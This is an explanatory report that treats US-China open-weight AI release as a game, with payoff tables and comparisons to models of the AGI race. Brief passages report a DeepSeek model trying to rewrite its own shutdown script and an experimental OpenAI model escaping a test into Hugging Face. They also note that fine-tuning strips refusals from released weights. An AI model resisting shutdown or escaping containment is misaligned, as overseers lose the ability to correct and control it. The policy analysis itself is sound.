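# Open-weight AI release between the United States and China as a coordination dilemma

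## What open-weight release is and why rival states might limit it together

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download, run and modify. American and Chinese companies build most of the world's strongest models. The leading American companies sell access to their best models and keep the weights private, while several Chinese companies publish theirs. Open publication spreads a useful technology cheaply and fast, but it also spreads any dangerous abilities the model has, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and it can't be undone. People everywhere can download a model from either country, so each country is affected by the other's releases, and a country that limits releases alone may lose customers and influence without becoming much safer. Whether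 the two could limit releases together, and on what terms, is a question for game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Weights and hosted services

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a long chain of multiplications and additions, in which the weights are the multipliers. Training starts with arbitrary weights and adjusts them step by step, using an enormous quantity of text, until the model predicts well. The trained weights are stored as a set of files. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has nearly 3 trillion parameters (another word for weights), according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). At one byte each, they would fill about three terabytes.

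People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term overstates what developers release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes the weights from the training data and the code, which many developers of "open" models keep private. Someone with only the weights can run a model and train it further, but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights on its own servers and sells access through a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests. Because every request passes through the developer's machines, the developer can screen it, refuse it, close the customer's account, or replace the model overnight. OpenAI described one use of this control in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy. OpenAI and Microsoft had found several state-linked hacking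 groups using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and had disrupted their work. OpenAI argued, in a passage quoted in NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* (2024), that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. The agency also noted that these hackers had been using closed models, which complicates the case for keeping models closed.

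### Why nobody can undo publication

Once other people have copies of a model's weights, the developer loses the control that a hosted service provides. It cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone can keep using and sharing the flawed one. Licences do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military researchers used weights from the American company Meta although the licence prohibited military use.

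Open-weight release also weakens a model's safeguards. A hosted model is usually protected both by filters on the provider's servers, which check requests and answers, and by refusal behaviour trained into the weights. The released weights don't include the filters. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, found that one DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script at a rate of 12% with the provider's filters active and 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

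A model keeps its refusals when its weights are released, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a small set of new examples and costs little. Özcan and colleagues add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they fine-tune it for an ordinary purpose, and that standard tests often don't detect the change.

Downloading a model does not by itself give someone a working weapon. The largest models need specialised hardware, though smaller ones run on a personal device. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, that much of the danger lies in the "harness", the software that lets a model run code and open files on its own. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models,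 but warned against taking that as proof of safety. Their warning has held up, because that record covers models much weaker than today's. On Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October 2026, solved 81%.

### What openness is good for

Open-weight release also has real benefits, some of which arise from the same loss of control as the risks. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send its records to anyone. A company can retrain the model for its own work, and no supplier can withdraw it or change it without notice. Open-weight models are also often cheaper (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

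Open weights also help security work. In the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a test and got into Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish their weights. Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions blocked some of the malicious code. Hall reports that it then used a Chinese open-weight model instead. Foerster describes a similar obstacle in universities, where academics who study attacks find it much harder to get the special access that some providers give to researchers who study defence.

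Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, objects to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few companies, an objection that would apply even if closed models were perfectly safe. The economic benefit of open-weight release is harder to establish. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, so they relied on estimates for open-source software, including one that it contributes about 2.2% of national GDP in the long run. These estimates give some indication of the gains from open-weight models but very little of the net effect, because ordinary software cannot help plan a cyberattack.

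### Who decides

Companies publish model weights, and governments rarely or never do. DeepSeek, the best known of the Chinese developers, stated in an earlier public document, *Model Mechanism and Training Methods of DeepSeek*, that it releases all its model weights. In December 2026 it adopted a policy that requires separate approvals for a hosted service and a release of weights. DeepSeek will test every candidate for publication without the server-side filters, because outside users will run it without them, and an ethics committee of at least seven members must consent for its more capable models, ChinaTechNews reports.

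Governments can encourage, permit, delay or forbid open-weight releases. The US Department of Energy promotes open-weight models through its Genesis Open Models Initiative. China's commerce ministry proposed in October 2026 that companies obtain approval before sharing frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, expect automatic approval for open-source releases. Some safety experts predict an American ban on open weights, but Hedlin thinks a ban would be a serious mistake.

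Treating "China" or "the United States" as one player with one set of preferences is therefore a simplification. Within two weeks in November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of its best model, while Alibaba, also Chinese, launched a new flagship without publishing its weights. The simplification does little harm if a government is able and willing to bind its companies, but otherwise the government's promise to a rival covers less than it seems to. An agreement between the two countries also would not cover companies elsewhere, such as Mistral in France.

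### Degrees of restraint

Release restraint means withholding or delaying publication of the weights of models above some level of dangerous capability. Under DeepSeek's new policy, the company will not publish the weights of any model that reaches the global frontier in a risk area such as cyberattack unless it has documented a sufficient safety margin, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). Alibaba's new flagship, Qwen4-Max, is a less clear case. Its weights stay closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships, as Stan (2026) reported in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. But keeping the weights closed also prevents rival hosts from selling the model, so Alibaba's decision may have had nothing to do with danger.

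A developer can also offer a model to paying users first and publish its weights later. Moonshot opened Kimi K3.1 Pro to paying users on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A delay can improve safety if defenders use it to find and fix the weaknesses the model would expose, but less than two weeks leaves little time for that.

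The third possibility is to publish a weakened version, and Moonshot's release is an unusually well-measured example. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data before the open release, saying it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Constantin reports that a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting software flaws, against 81% for the published version. The published version therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, which scored 33.3%. Moonshot could argue that it kept to its aim, since a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, had already scored 85.7% by Moonshot's own count.

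If DeepSeek judges the remaining risk of a model unacceptable, it may suspend the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), a report from the technology desk of a Chinese news portal.

### The models on offer in December 2026

The leading American models are closed: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini 4. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that on launch day the model scored 55 on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, two points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2. After closing its flagship, Alibaba released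 the weights of a much smaller related model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in early December, TechNode reported.

Western companies also release open-weight models. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, a model for programming and office work, on 1 December. Its accompanying comparison (Amazon, 2026) also lists Mistral's Large 4, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as open-weight models. Ergo solved 65.4% of programming tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses, compared with 58.6% for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 39.4% for Mistral Large 4 and 85.3% for the closed Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi did better than Ergo on most of the public tests in the same comparison, so the Chinese lead among open-weight models has narrowed but not disappeared.

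### Why one country's restraint may not be enough

Suppose Washington forbade American companies to publish any model above a certain level of skill at cyberattack. A criminal would look for another model good enough for the same use, and might find one from China. Stoica argues to Hall that once capable models are freely available, limits on American developers are unlikely to keep comparable abilities from malicious people elsewhere. He is surely right about abilities that somebody has already published. For more advanced abilities, no free substitute exists yet, so restraint does delay access, but the length of the delay may depend on the rival's next release.

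The country that holds back also loses the adoption gain, meaning the business, influence, technical standards and talent a state gets when developers worldwide build on its models. In 2024 NTIA expected wide use of American open models to help the United States set global norms for AI. It also worried that rival states would build on those models and partly offset the effect of American controls on advanced chips. At that time many American open models were ahead of most closed models built elsewhere. China now has the stronger open models, and both considerations apply to it.

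The case for limiting release together is that if both countries hold back, neither undermines the other's restraint by supplying substitute models, and neither takes the other's users. Hedlin doubts that they can reach such an agreement while they are so unequal. A United States with no frontier open-weight models of its own would give up nothing under the limits it proposed, and Beijing could see the proposal as a pretext for crippling Chinese industry. He wants America to build up its open-weight models first, so that the two governments' commitments become comparable. But an industry built on publishing weights would have its own reasons to oppose a limit later.

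### The vocabulary of games

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players each choose an action and the result for each depends on what all of them choose. A payoff is the value a player places on a result. It covers everything the player cares about, so a government's payoff from publication would include the adoption gain and the damage that misuse does at home. Often it is enough to know how a player ranks the results, without exact amounts.

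Two bakeries in a small town are each deciding whether to open on Sundays. The townspeople buy the same amount of bread each week either way. If one bakery opens alone, it takes customers from the other, and the extra sales more than cover the day's wages. If the other is already open, staying shut means losing customers to it. Each bakery therefore does better by opening, whatever the other does, which makes opening what game theorists call a dominant choice. So both open and work a seventh day for the same weekly sales. This outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that neither bakery can do better by changing only its own choice. Both would be better off if both stayed shut, but that would require them to act together.

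Many games have no dominant choice. On a road without rules, a driver does best to keep left if she expects oncoming drivers to keep left, and right if she expects them to keep right. Everyone keeping left and everyone keeping right are both equilibria, and drivers' expectations determine which one occurs. A public announcement is enough to establish one of them, because no driver gains by ignoring it. If the bakeries announced that they would close on Sundays, each would still profit from opening. They would need a law, or the prospect of many future Sundays on which a cheated bakery could retaliate.

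A government has reason to publish its models regardless of what its rival does if the gain from adoption outweighs the harm in either case. But if it publishes only because it expects its rival to publish, good reason to expect restraint could change its choice.

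## The release decision as a two-player game

We can use a small game to compare precisely what a state gains by publishing a model with the harm it suffers. The game below is original to this report, and its numbers are invented to show which comparisons matter, not how large the real stakes are. Researchers have built more detailed models of openness. One of them, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), also deals with the release of finished models rather than openness during development.

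### The four outcomes

Suppose the United States and China each have a finished model with about the same dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer systems. Each decides whether to publish the weights without knowing what the other will do. If both withhold, each gets a payoff of 0, which is the baseline for comparing the other outcomes. The developers can still sell access to their models in this case.

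A state that publishes alone collects the full adoption gain, *a*, as developers worldwide build on its model. It also suffers a harm, *h*, because criminals anywhere can use the model against its hospitals, banks and power grids. The rival suffers the same *h*, plus a loss, *l*, of users and influence to the publisher. If both publish, they share the world's developers and each gains a smaller amount, *s*. Each still suffers *h*, along with any extra harm, *e*, from the second model. The extra harm should be small, because a criminal who has one capable model gets little from another that does the same things.

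The payoffs to either state are therefore:

| | Rival withholds | Rival publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Withhold** | 0 | −h − l |
| **Publish** | a − h | s − h − e |

### Why withholding alone achieves little

If the rival has published, a state gets −*h* − *l* by withholding and *s* − *h* − *e* by publishing. The harm *h* cancels out, so publishing is better whenever *s* + *l* is greater than *e*. Let *a* = 4, *l* = 2, *s* = 1 and *e* = 0.5. A state that matches the rival then gains 3 and loses 0.5, whatever the size of *h*. However dangerous the ability is, everyone already has it, so a state can't undo any of the harm by keeping its own model private. Ion Stoica's doubts about limits that bind only American developers rest on this reasoning.

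The cancellation depends on the two models being comparable. If one state's model is much stronger, publishing it gives the public abilities that the rival's release did not, and *e* is no longer small. With the numbers above, the stronger state would prefer to withhold its model once *e* exceeds 3, even if its rival has already published. That would fit with American companies keeping their best models closed while Chinese companies publish somewhat weaker ones. But American companies also make money by selling access, so keeping their models closed is poor evidence that they fear the harm.

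If the rival withholds, publishing gives *a* − *h* and withholding gives 0, so publishing is better only if *a* is greater than *h*. Here the harm counts in full because it would not happen without the release.

### Deadlock, dilemma and assurance

Keeping the other numbers fixed and changing only *h* produces three different games.

| Harm *h* | Both withhold | Publish alone | Both publish | Withhold alone | Game |
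|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 0.2 | −2.3 | Deadlock |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −2.5 | −5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 6 | 0 | −2 | −5.5 | −8 | Assurance game |

At h = 0.3, both states publish and are right to, because each gets 0.2, slightly more than the 0 it would get from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this a deadlock. A treaty requiring mutual restraint would benefit neither state.

At h = 3, each state still does better by publishing, regardless of what the other does. It gets 1 instead of 0 if the other doesn't publish, and −2.5 instead of −5 if the other does. But both states now end up with −2.5, when they would each have had 0 if neither had published. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the same structure as the example of the two bakeries that open on Sundays.

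At h = 6, a state that publishes alone loses more than it gains, so a state that is sure of its rival's restraint will hold back too. A state that expects its rival to publish will also publish, because its payoff is −5.5 if it publishes and −8 if it holds back. This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which mutual restraint and mutual publication are both equilibria and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

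The boundaries are at h = s − e and h = a, which are 0.5 and 4 here. The loss *l* that a state suffers when only its rival publishes affects neither boundary, so the fear of falling behind, however strong, cannot by itself turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that at *h* = 6 a state thinks its rival will withhold with probability *q*. Compared with publishing, withholding leaves the state *h* − *a* = 2 better off if the rival also withholds, and *s* + *l* − *e* = 2.5 worse off if the rival publishes. Withholding is therefore the better choice only if 2*q* > 2.5(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 5/9, about 56%. If *l* were 6 instead of 2, the state would need to be about 76% sure that its rival would withhold. If *l* stayed at 2 but the capability were more frightening, with *h* at 10, about 29% would be enough.

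Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a similar conclusion in a much richer model. Two firms develop a technology until they choose to stop, and as long as either continues, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. In one version, each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did, but suspects that its rival will never stop. When that suspicion is strong, both race until disaster comes. When it is moderate, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. When it is weak, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but note that the model may also apply to the United States and China.

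A series of releases can be a dilemma even if no single release is one. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with this structure. In each round, a player gets 1 if both play safe and 2 if both play unsafe, so a single round is a deadlock. But over the whole race, unsafe play builds up a risk that the player loses everything. Without that risk, always playing safe is worth 59 and always playing unsafe is worth 68. Mutual safety is therefore better if the total risk is above about 13%, although unsafe play stays tempting in every round. Model releases could work the same way. At h = 0.3, ten rounds of mutual publication earn each state a total of 2. A cumulative harm greater than 2 would leave both worse off than if they had held back throughout, but it would not be evident from any single release.

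### When only one side is tempted

The two countries may not be equally exposed. Suppose publication causes a harm of 3 to one and 6 to the other, with everything else as before. The less exposed state does better by publishing, whatever its rival does. The more exposed state would withhold if its rival did too, but it can work out that the rival will publish. So it also publishes, because −5.5 is better than −8. They end up with −2.5 and −5.5, though both would have preferred the 0 they would get if neither published.

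One tempted player is therefore enough to cause mutual publication. The temptation could equally come from a large adoption gain. A state with h = 6 and a = 7 is in the same position as one with h = 3 and a = 4, since each gains 1 by publishing alone. China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, may well have more to gain from adoption than the United States, so it could be tempted even if it feared misuse just as much.

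The more exposed state can bargain with its rival. It loses 5.5 if both publish, while the rival gives up only 1 by withholding. It could offer a concession worth between 1 and 5.5, for example on trade, on condition that the rival withholds, and both would be better off. The concession would have to continue for as long as the restraint did, because a rival that had already received the whole concession would again be tempted to publish.

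Unequal capability can lead to a different outcome. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the race to build superintelligence and finds a range of cases in which the leading state pauses while the one behind keeps racing. The leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and racing would add a serious risk of catastrophe, while the laggard still sees a small chance to overtake. In the release game this corresponds to a large *e*, where a state with a much stronger model keeps it private even after its rival has published.

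### Repeated releases

New models appear every few months, so a state that publishes today may face retaliation in the next generation. Take h = 3 again and treat each generation as a new round with the same payoffs. Suppose both states follow a grim trigger strategy, withholding until one of them publishes and publishing everything from then on.

Holding back earns 0 in every round. Publishing first earns 1 in the current round and −2.5 in every later one. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that the round after next has weight δ², and so on. The total from publishing first is then

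1 − 2.5(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 1 − 2.5δ/(1 − δ).

This is at most 0 when δ is at least 2/7, or about 0.29. A government that cares about the next generation of models at least a third as much as the present one would therefore hold back.

For other levels of harm h in the dilemma range, the required weight is (4 − h)/3.5. It is 0.86 at h = 1 and falls to zero at h = 4, where the temptation disappears. Restraint is therefore hardest to sustain when the harm is only moderately larger than the shared gain from publishing.

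The threat is believable because publishing is each state's best reply once the other is publishing. But retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates, since both lose 2.5 per round. Both would soon want to return to withholding their models, and a state that expects this to happen quickly has less to fear from retaliation. If retaliation lasts only one round, the required weight rises from 0.29 to 0.4. The threat also works only if the sequence of model generations has no known end. If both governments knew which generation would be the last, neither could be punished for publishing it, so both would. The threat would then not deter them from publishing the generation before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier generation.

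Because nobody can recall published weights, retaliation affects only future models. Two companies that have fought a price war can raise their prices again and recover their old position, but two states that go back to withholding still live with every model they released in the meantime. A release might also be decisive, either by giving criminals a means of attack that defenders never manage to block or by making the world's developers dependent on the publisher in a way that no later model can undo. Retaliation could then take little away. If each publication ends the contest with some probability, the threat of retaliation deters a state that values the future as much as the present only if that probability is at most 5/7. For a state that gives the next round half the weight of this one, the limit is 3/7.

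A state cannot release a model's weights secretly and still benefit from their adoption, because developers have to find the weights to use them. A rival can download the same files within hours and test them.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show how much this visibility matters. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at its own speed, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research. If each firm sees the other's progress immediately, permanent joint pacing, in which both keep level with safety research, is an equilibrium whenever both prefer it to joint racing. A firm gains nothing by cheating because its rival responds immediately. If firms can hide their progress until deployment, pacing at intermediate levels of risk can last only if the delay before deployment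 is short, since a longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead. A promise not to *publish* a dangerous model mostly avoids this problem, unlike a promise not to *develop* one.

A fast response can even remove the temptation within a single round. Suppose the rival keeps a comparable model ready and publishes it after the first publisher has had the market to itself for a fraction *f* of the round. At h = 3 the first publisher gets 4f + (1 − f) from adoption and suffers 3.5 in harm, for a total of 3f − 2.5. Publishing first is worthwhile only if *f* is above five-sixths. The rival would gain by matching at any point before that, so the first publisher should expect it to. This assumes that adoption builds evenly and that users are willing to switch. If developers stay with whichever model they adopt first, a short head start could be worth nearly all of *a*.

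The release game also differs from the one in *Racing to Ruin* in which step is final. In the paper, a firm that stops can never start again, so each firm would like to stop second. Fudenberg and Koh find that better monitoring can at first make early stopping less likely, because a firm then loses less by waiting for its rival. A state that withholds a model gives up much less, because it can still publish the model later. Its only loss from going first is what it loses between the rival's release and its own. Restraint over releases should therefore be easier to try than a permanent halt to development.

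Even so, two governments could see the same release and disagree about whether it broke a promise. Moonshot, for example, weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing it, but the model kept most of its ability to exploit software flaws. A government also cannot always tell whether its rival approved a release or failed to stop a company, and permanent retaliation is a harsh response to an accident.

### Publishers in other countries

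In the game so far, the two states control the whole supply of dangerous open-weight models. If a company in a third country publishes a comparable model regardless of what they do, both states suffer *h* and lose users to the newcomer, so each faces roughly the choice it would face if its rival had published. Each does better by publishing as long as the gain in users outweighs the small extra harm. An agreement between Washington and Beijing not to publish would protect neither state even if both kept it, and they probably would not keep it for long.

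Economists call this a weakest-link public good, a shared benefit whose level depends on whoever contributes least. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, contrasts it with the usual public good, where contributions add up, and with the best-shot kind, where only the largest one counts. Here the shared benefit is the world's protection from a published capability, and its level depends on the least restrained publisher.

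Hirshleifer's main result is that people fall less far short of what would be best for the group in a weakest-link case than when contributions add up. When contributions add up, each person can do less and rely on what the others provide. In a weakest-link case, anyone who does less lowers the level for everybody, including themselves. He uses this to explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters, when survival may depend on everyone doing their duty. The result carries over to model releases only where *h* is greater than *a*, because a publisher for whom *a* is greater comes out ahead by publishing.

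Small countries and private companies are most likely to be in that position. A company gets much of the gain from adoption, while the harm falls mostly on other people. Restraint by everyone also becomes less likely as the number of possible publishers grows. If each publisher independently has a 90% chance of holding back, two publishers will both hold back 81% of the time, but ten will all hold back only 35% of the time. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more states to their model would leave less room for a pause.

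The argument applies only to capabilities that third countries can reach. In Amazon's comparison of programming ability, France's Mistral Large 4 scored far below both Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed Claude Opus 5.5. Programming ability is only a rough guide to skill at cyberattack, but the gap suggests that only the United States and China still have the strongest models. An agreement between them would be futile for capabilities that Mistral or its peers could release, but it could delay access to more advanced ones.

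### How others model the race to build

Most game theory about the United States and China deals with who builds the most powerful AI first, not who publishes it. For example, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one country will reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to take over most intellectual work. The winner receives *A*, and the other country receives a smaller amount, *B*. Countries that move at the same pace are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower one wins with probability *x*, which is less than half. If either accelerates, the added risk of catastrophe reduces both countries' payoffs by *c*.

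A country that accelerates against a careful rival raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. It gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) but suffers harm *c*. If the gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise it is an assurance game, which the paper calls a coordination game. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the dividing line is *c* = 2. Once one country accelerates, both suffer *c* whatever the other does, so *c* doesn't affect the other's choice, just as *h* doesn't in the release game. In both games, then, the harm can deter a country from going first but not from following.

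The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by a philosophy teacher, argues against people who say that a race to superintelligence cannot be stopped. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued in 2024 that any arms control deal would be unstable, because a country that fell months behind might stay behind forever. Another, Hunter Ash, argued that deterrence works only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

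In the essay's game, nothing happens if neither side builds. A side that builds alone has probability *q* of losing control of its AI, which would be a disaster of size *D* for everyone. Otherwise it wins *W* and the other side loses the same amount. If both build, each is equally likely to win. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD, which is negative when *q* exceeds W/(W + D). Above that threshold, the game is a stag hunt. If disaster is as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 50%, as Ash thought. If disaster is nine times as bad, it is 10%, and if 99 times as bad, 1%. The size of the loser's loss doesn't affect the threshold, just as *l* didn't in the release game.

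The algebra is right, and it refutes the claim that any race with a large prize must be a prisoner's dilemma. But Aschenbrenner's worry is stronger than the essay's title suggests. A ruinous defeat doesn't change the type of game, but it raises the confidence each side needs before it will hold back. The essay partly acknowledges this when it calls verification and assurance the hard part. A reader objected that victory might be worth as much as catastrophe is bad, since the winner could shape the whole future, which would bring the required confidence back to 50%.

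Others who study the race to build AI have also favoured the assurance game as a model. Katzke and Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), call a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, with one equilibrium in which both states cooperate and another in which both race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), rank mutual restraint first, racing alone second, mutual racing third and holding back alone last. The payoffs in the release game at h = 6 have the same order.

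Roussel and colleagues show how wide the range of disagreement can be. They assume that the winner's system has a 15% risk of causing catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built, their formulas make racing the only equilibrium if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both equilibria. Above that, each state pauses even if the other races.

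RAND's second model is more pessimistic. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but both choose to sabotage each other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that build up over time, including the spread of dangerous technology. The result for repeated play is a reason not to rely on the 2/7 calculation, which assumes that a state can answer a release only with releases of its own. States that can also sabotage or attack each other have more to fear from a long rivalry.

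### From building to publishing

Two results from these models apply directly to release: shared harm cancels out, and whether the game is a dilemma or an assurance game depends on how the gain from moving first compares with the harm. The estimates of how bad the harm would be do not carry over. The essay cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, who have both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, but they were talking about humanity losing control of AI. A published model that helps criminals break into banks would be a much smaller disaster. The case for an assurance game is therefore weaker for publishing a model than for building one, unless the model could help someone cause mass casualties or would itself be hard to control.

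Deadlock is also more likely. In Abraham and colleagues' game, two countries that both accelerate compete for the same prize as two that don't, and also incur *c*, so mutual restraint is always better for them. When both countries release their models, however, they create a new benefit, because hospitals, companies and researchers everywhere get cheap tools, and some of that benefit returns to the publishers. For most models this shared gain probably exceeds the harm, so the two governments have no reason to restrain them. A sensible agreement would cover only the few models for which the harm is larger.

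A country also gives up less by withholding a finished model than by staying out of the race to build one. It can still use the model and charge for access, whereas a country that stays out of the race may end up without the technology. This weakens the argument that restraint means surrender. Ash, quoted in the essay, objects that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligent AI is already using it. That objection does not apply to publication because, as with nuclear weapons, each country can keep an unpublished model in reserve and release it if the other publishes first, although doing so would add to the harm it suffers.

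Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in each of which AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and its arrival ends the game. Cooperation is easier to sustain when *p* is high, because the returns along the way then count for more than the final prize. The finality of AGI applies only partly to model releases. Most releases are far from final, and another follows within months, which favours cooperation. A release that gave away a decisive capability would be closer to the arrival of AGI, and an agreement would most need to prevent that kind of release.

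Abraham and colleagues also acknowledge that their payoffs combine the benefits of developing a technology with those of spreading it, a limitation that matters more here than in their own setting. The United States may care more about building the most advanced models, and China more about getting models widely used. If so, both countries could see the race to build as an assurance game and still disagree about publication, with only China tempted to publish.

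## Formal models of who publishes and whom withholding delays

The release game represents the gain from publishing as a single number. In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) split that number into the publisher's gain and its competitors' gain from the release. Their model explains why players who are behind tend to publish first, but it leaves out the harm from publication. Two other papers from 2026 address that harm and examine whom withholding delays and for how long.

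### When publishing improves a player's position

The players in *Why Open Source?* are companies or countries racing to advance AI. A player that publishes its model gets benefits such as bug fixes and improvements from outsiders and a reputation that attracts recruits. Its competitors benefit too, because they can study the model and build on it. Let *g* be the publisher's gain and *k* the gain to a particular competitor. A player's position is its own progress, plus *g* if it publishes, plus whatever it gains from other players' releases. Its payoff is its position minus that of its best competitor, so it cares only about how far ahead or behind it is.

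Under the paper's rule, a player therefore benefits from publishing when *g* is larger than the rise this causes in the best competitor's position. In an invented example, three players have kept their models closed and stand at 100, 90 and 60, and each would gain 3 from the community by publishing.

| Player | Own gain from publishing | Effect on its best competitor | Publishes? |
|---|---|---|---|
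| Leader (100) | 3 | Second player rises from 90 to 100 | No |
| Second (90) | 3 | Leader rises from 100 to 104 | No |
| Third (60) | 3 | Leader rises from 100 to 101 | Yes |

The third player publishes because the leader has little to learn from a model so far behind its own. The second player might gain much more, say 8 points, but it would then stand at 98, still below the leader, so the third player loses nothing. The leader has the opposite incentive, because the others can learn most from its model. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that when every player keeps its model closed, weaker players have the strongest reason to start publishing.

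Release records fit this pattern. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, compared major language models with the best open model available when each came out. Each additional ten points of lead on a 100-point benchmark was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of open release. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) also reports that developers give more open access to weaker models. Neither finding shows that developers consider their rivals' progress, though. In Habibi's explanation, a company with a large lead can earn revenue by charging for access, while a company with a small lead may earn more by letting outsiders improve the model and then using it in its own products.

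Neither explanation easily accounts for Moonshot's decision to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was close to the frontier at the time. If the theory is right, Moonshot must expect an unusually large gain from the community or care about something other than its position in the race.

If Chinese models catch up, American developers will have more to learn from them, and *k* will rise. China would then have less reason to publish, even without an agreement.

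### Two rivals with nothing to trade

With only two players, each one's best competitor is always the other. Publishing changes a player's payoff by *g* − *k* whatever the other does, so each player publishes if and only if *g* is greater than *k*.

Suppose the United States and China start level. If China publishes, it gains 3 and the United States gains 1. If the United States publishes, it gains 3 and China gains 6. China publishes and the United States doesn't, which leaves China 2 ahead. The United States would like to prevent this, but it would give up at most 2 in exchange for China not publishing, and China would accept no less than 2.

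In the two-player model, one player's lead is the other's deficit, so their payoffs always sum to zero and no agreement can make both better off. Adding weaker players does not change this for the two leaders, as long as each remains the other's closest competitor. If each would gain 2 by publishing, both publish and end up level again, as they would have if both had held back. In the Sunday example, by contrast, mutual restraint would save the bakeries a day's wages.

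Mladenovic and colleagues omit the harm that both players suffer, which could make a bargain worthwhile. If the players care only about their relative position, an equal harm to both changes nothing because it cancels out. It matters only if they also care about the harm itself. If each player still gains 2 on the other by publishing, but any publication also lowers each player's payoff by 1, a player that publishes alone gets 1, and each gets −1 if both publish. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If the harm is 3, publishing alone gives −1, and the game becomes an assurance game. A fairly small concern for their own hospitals and banks is therefore enough to give two rival governments a reason for mutual restraint.

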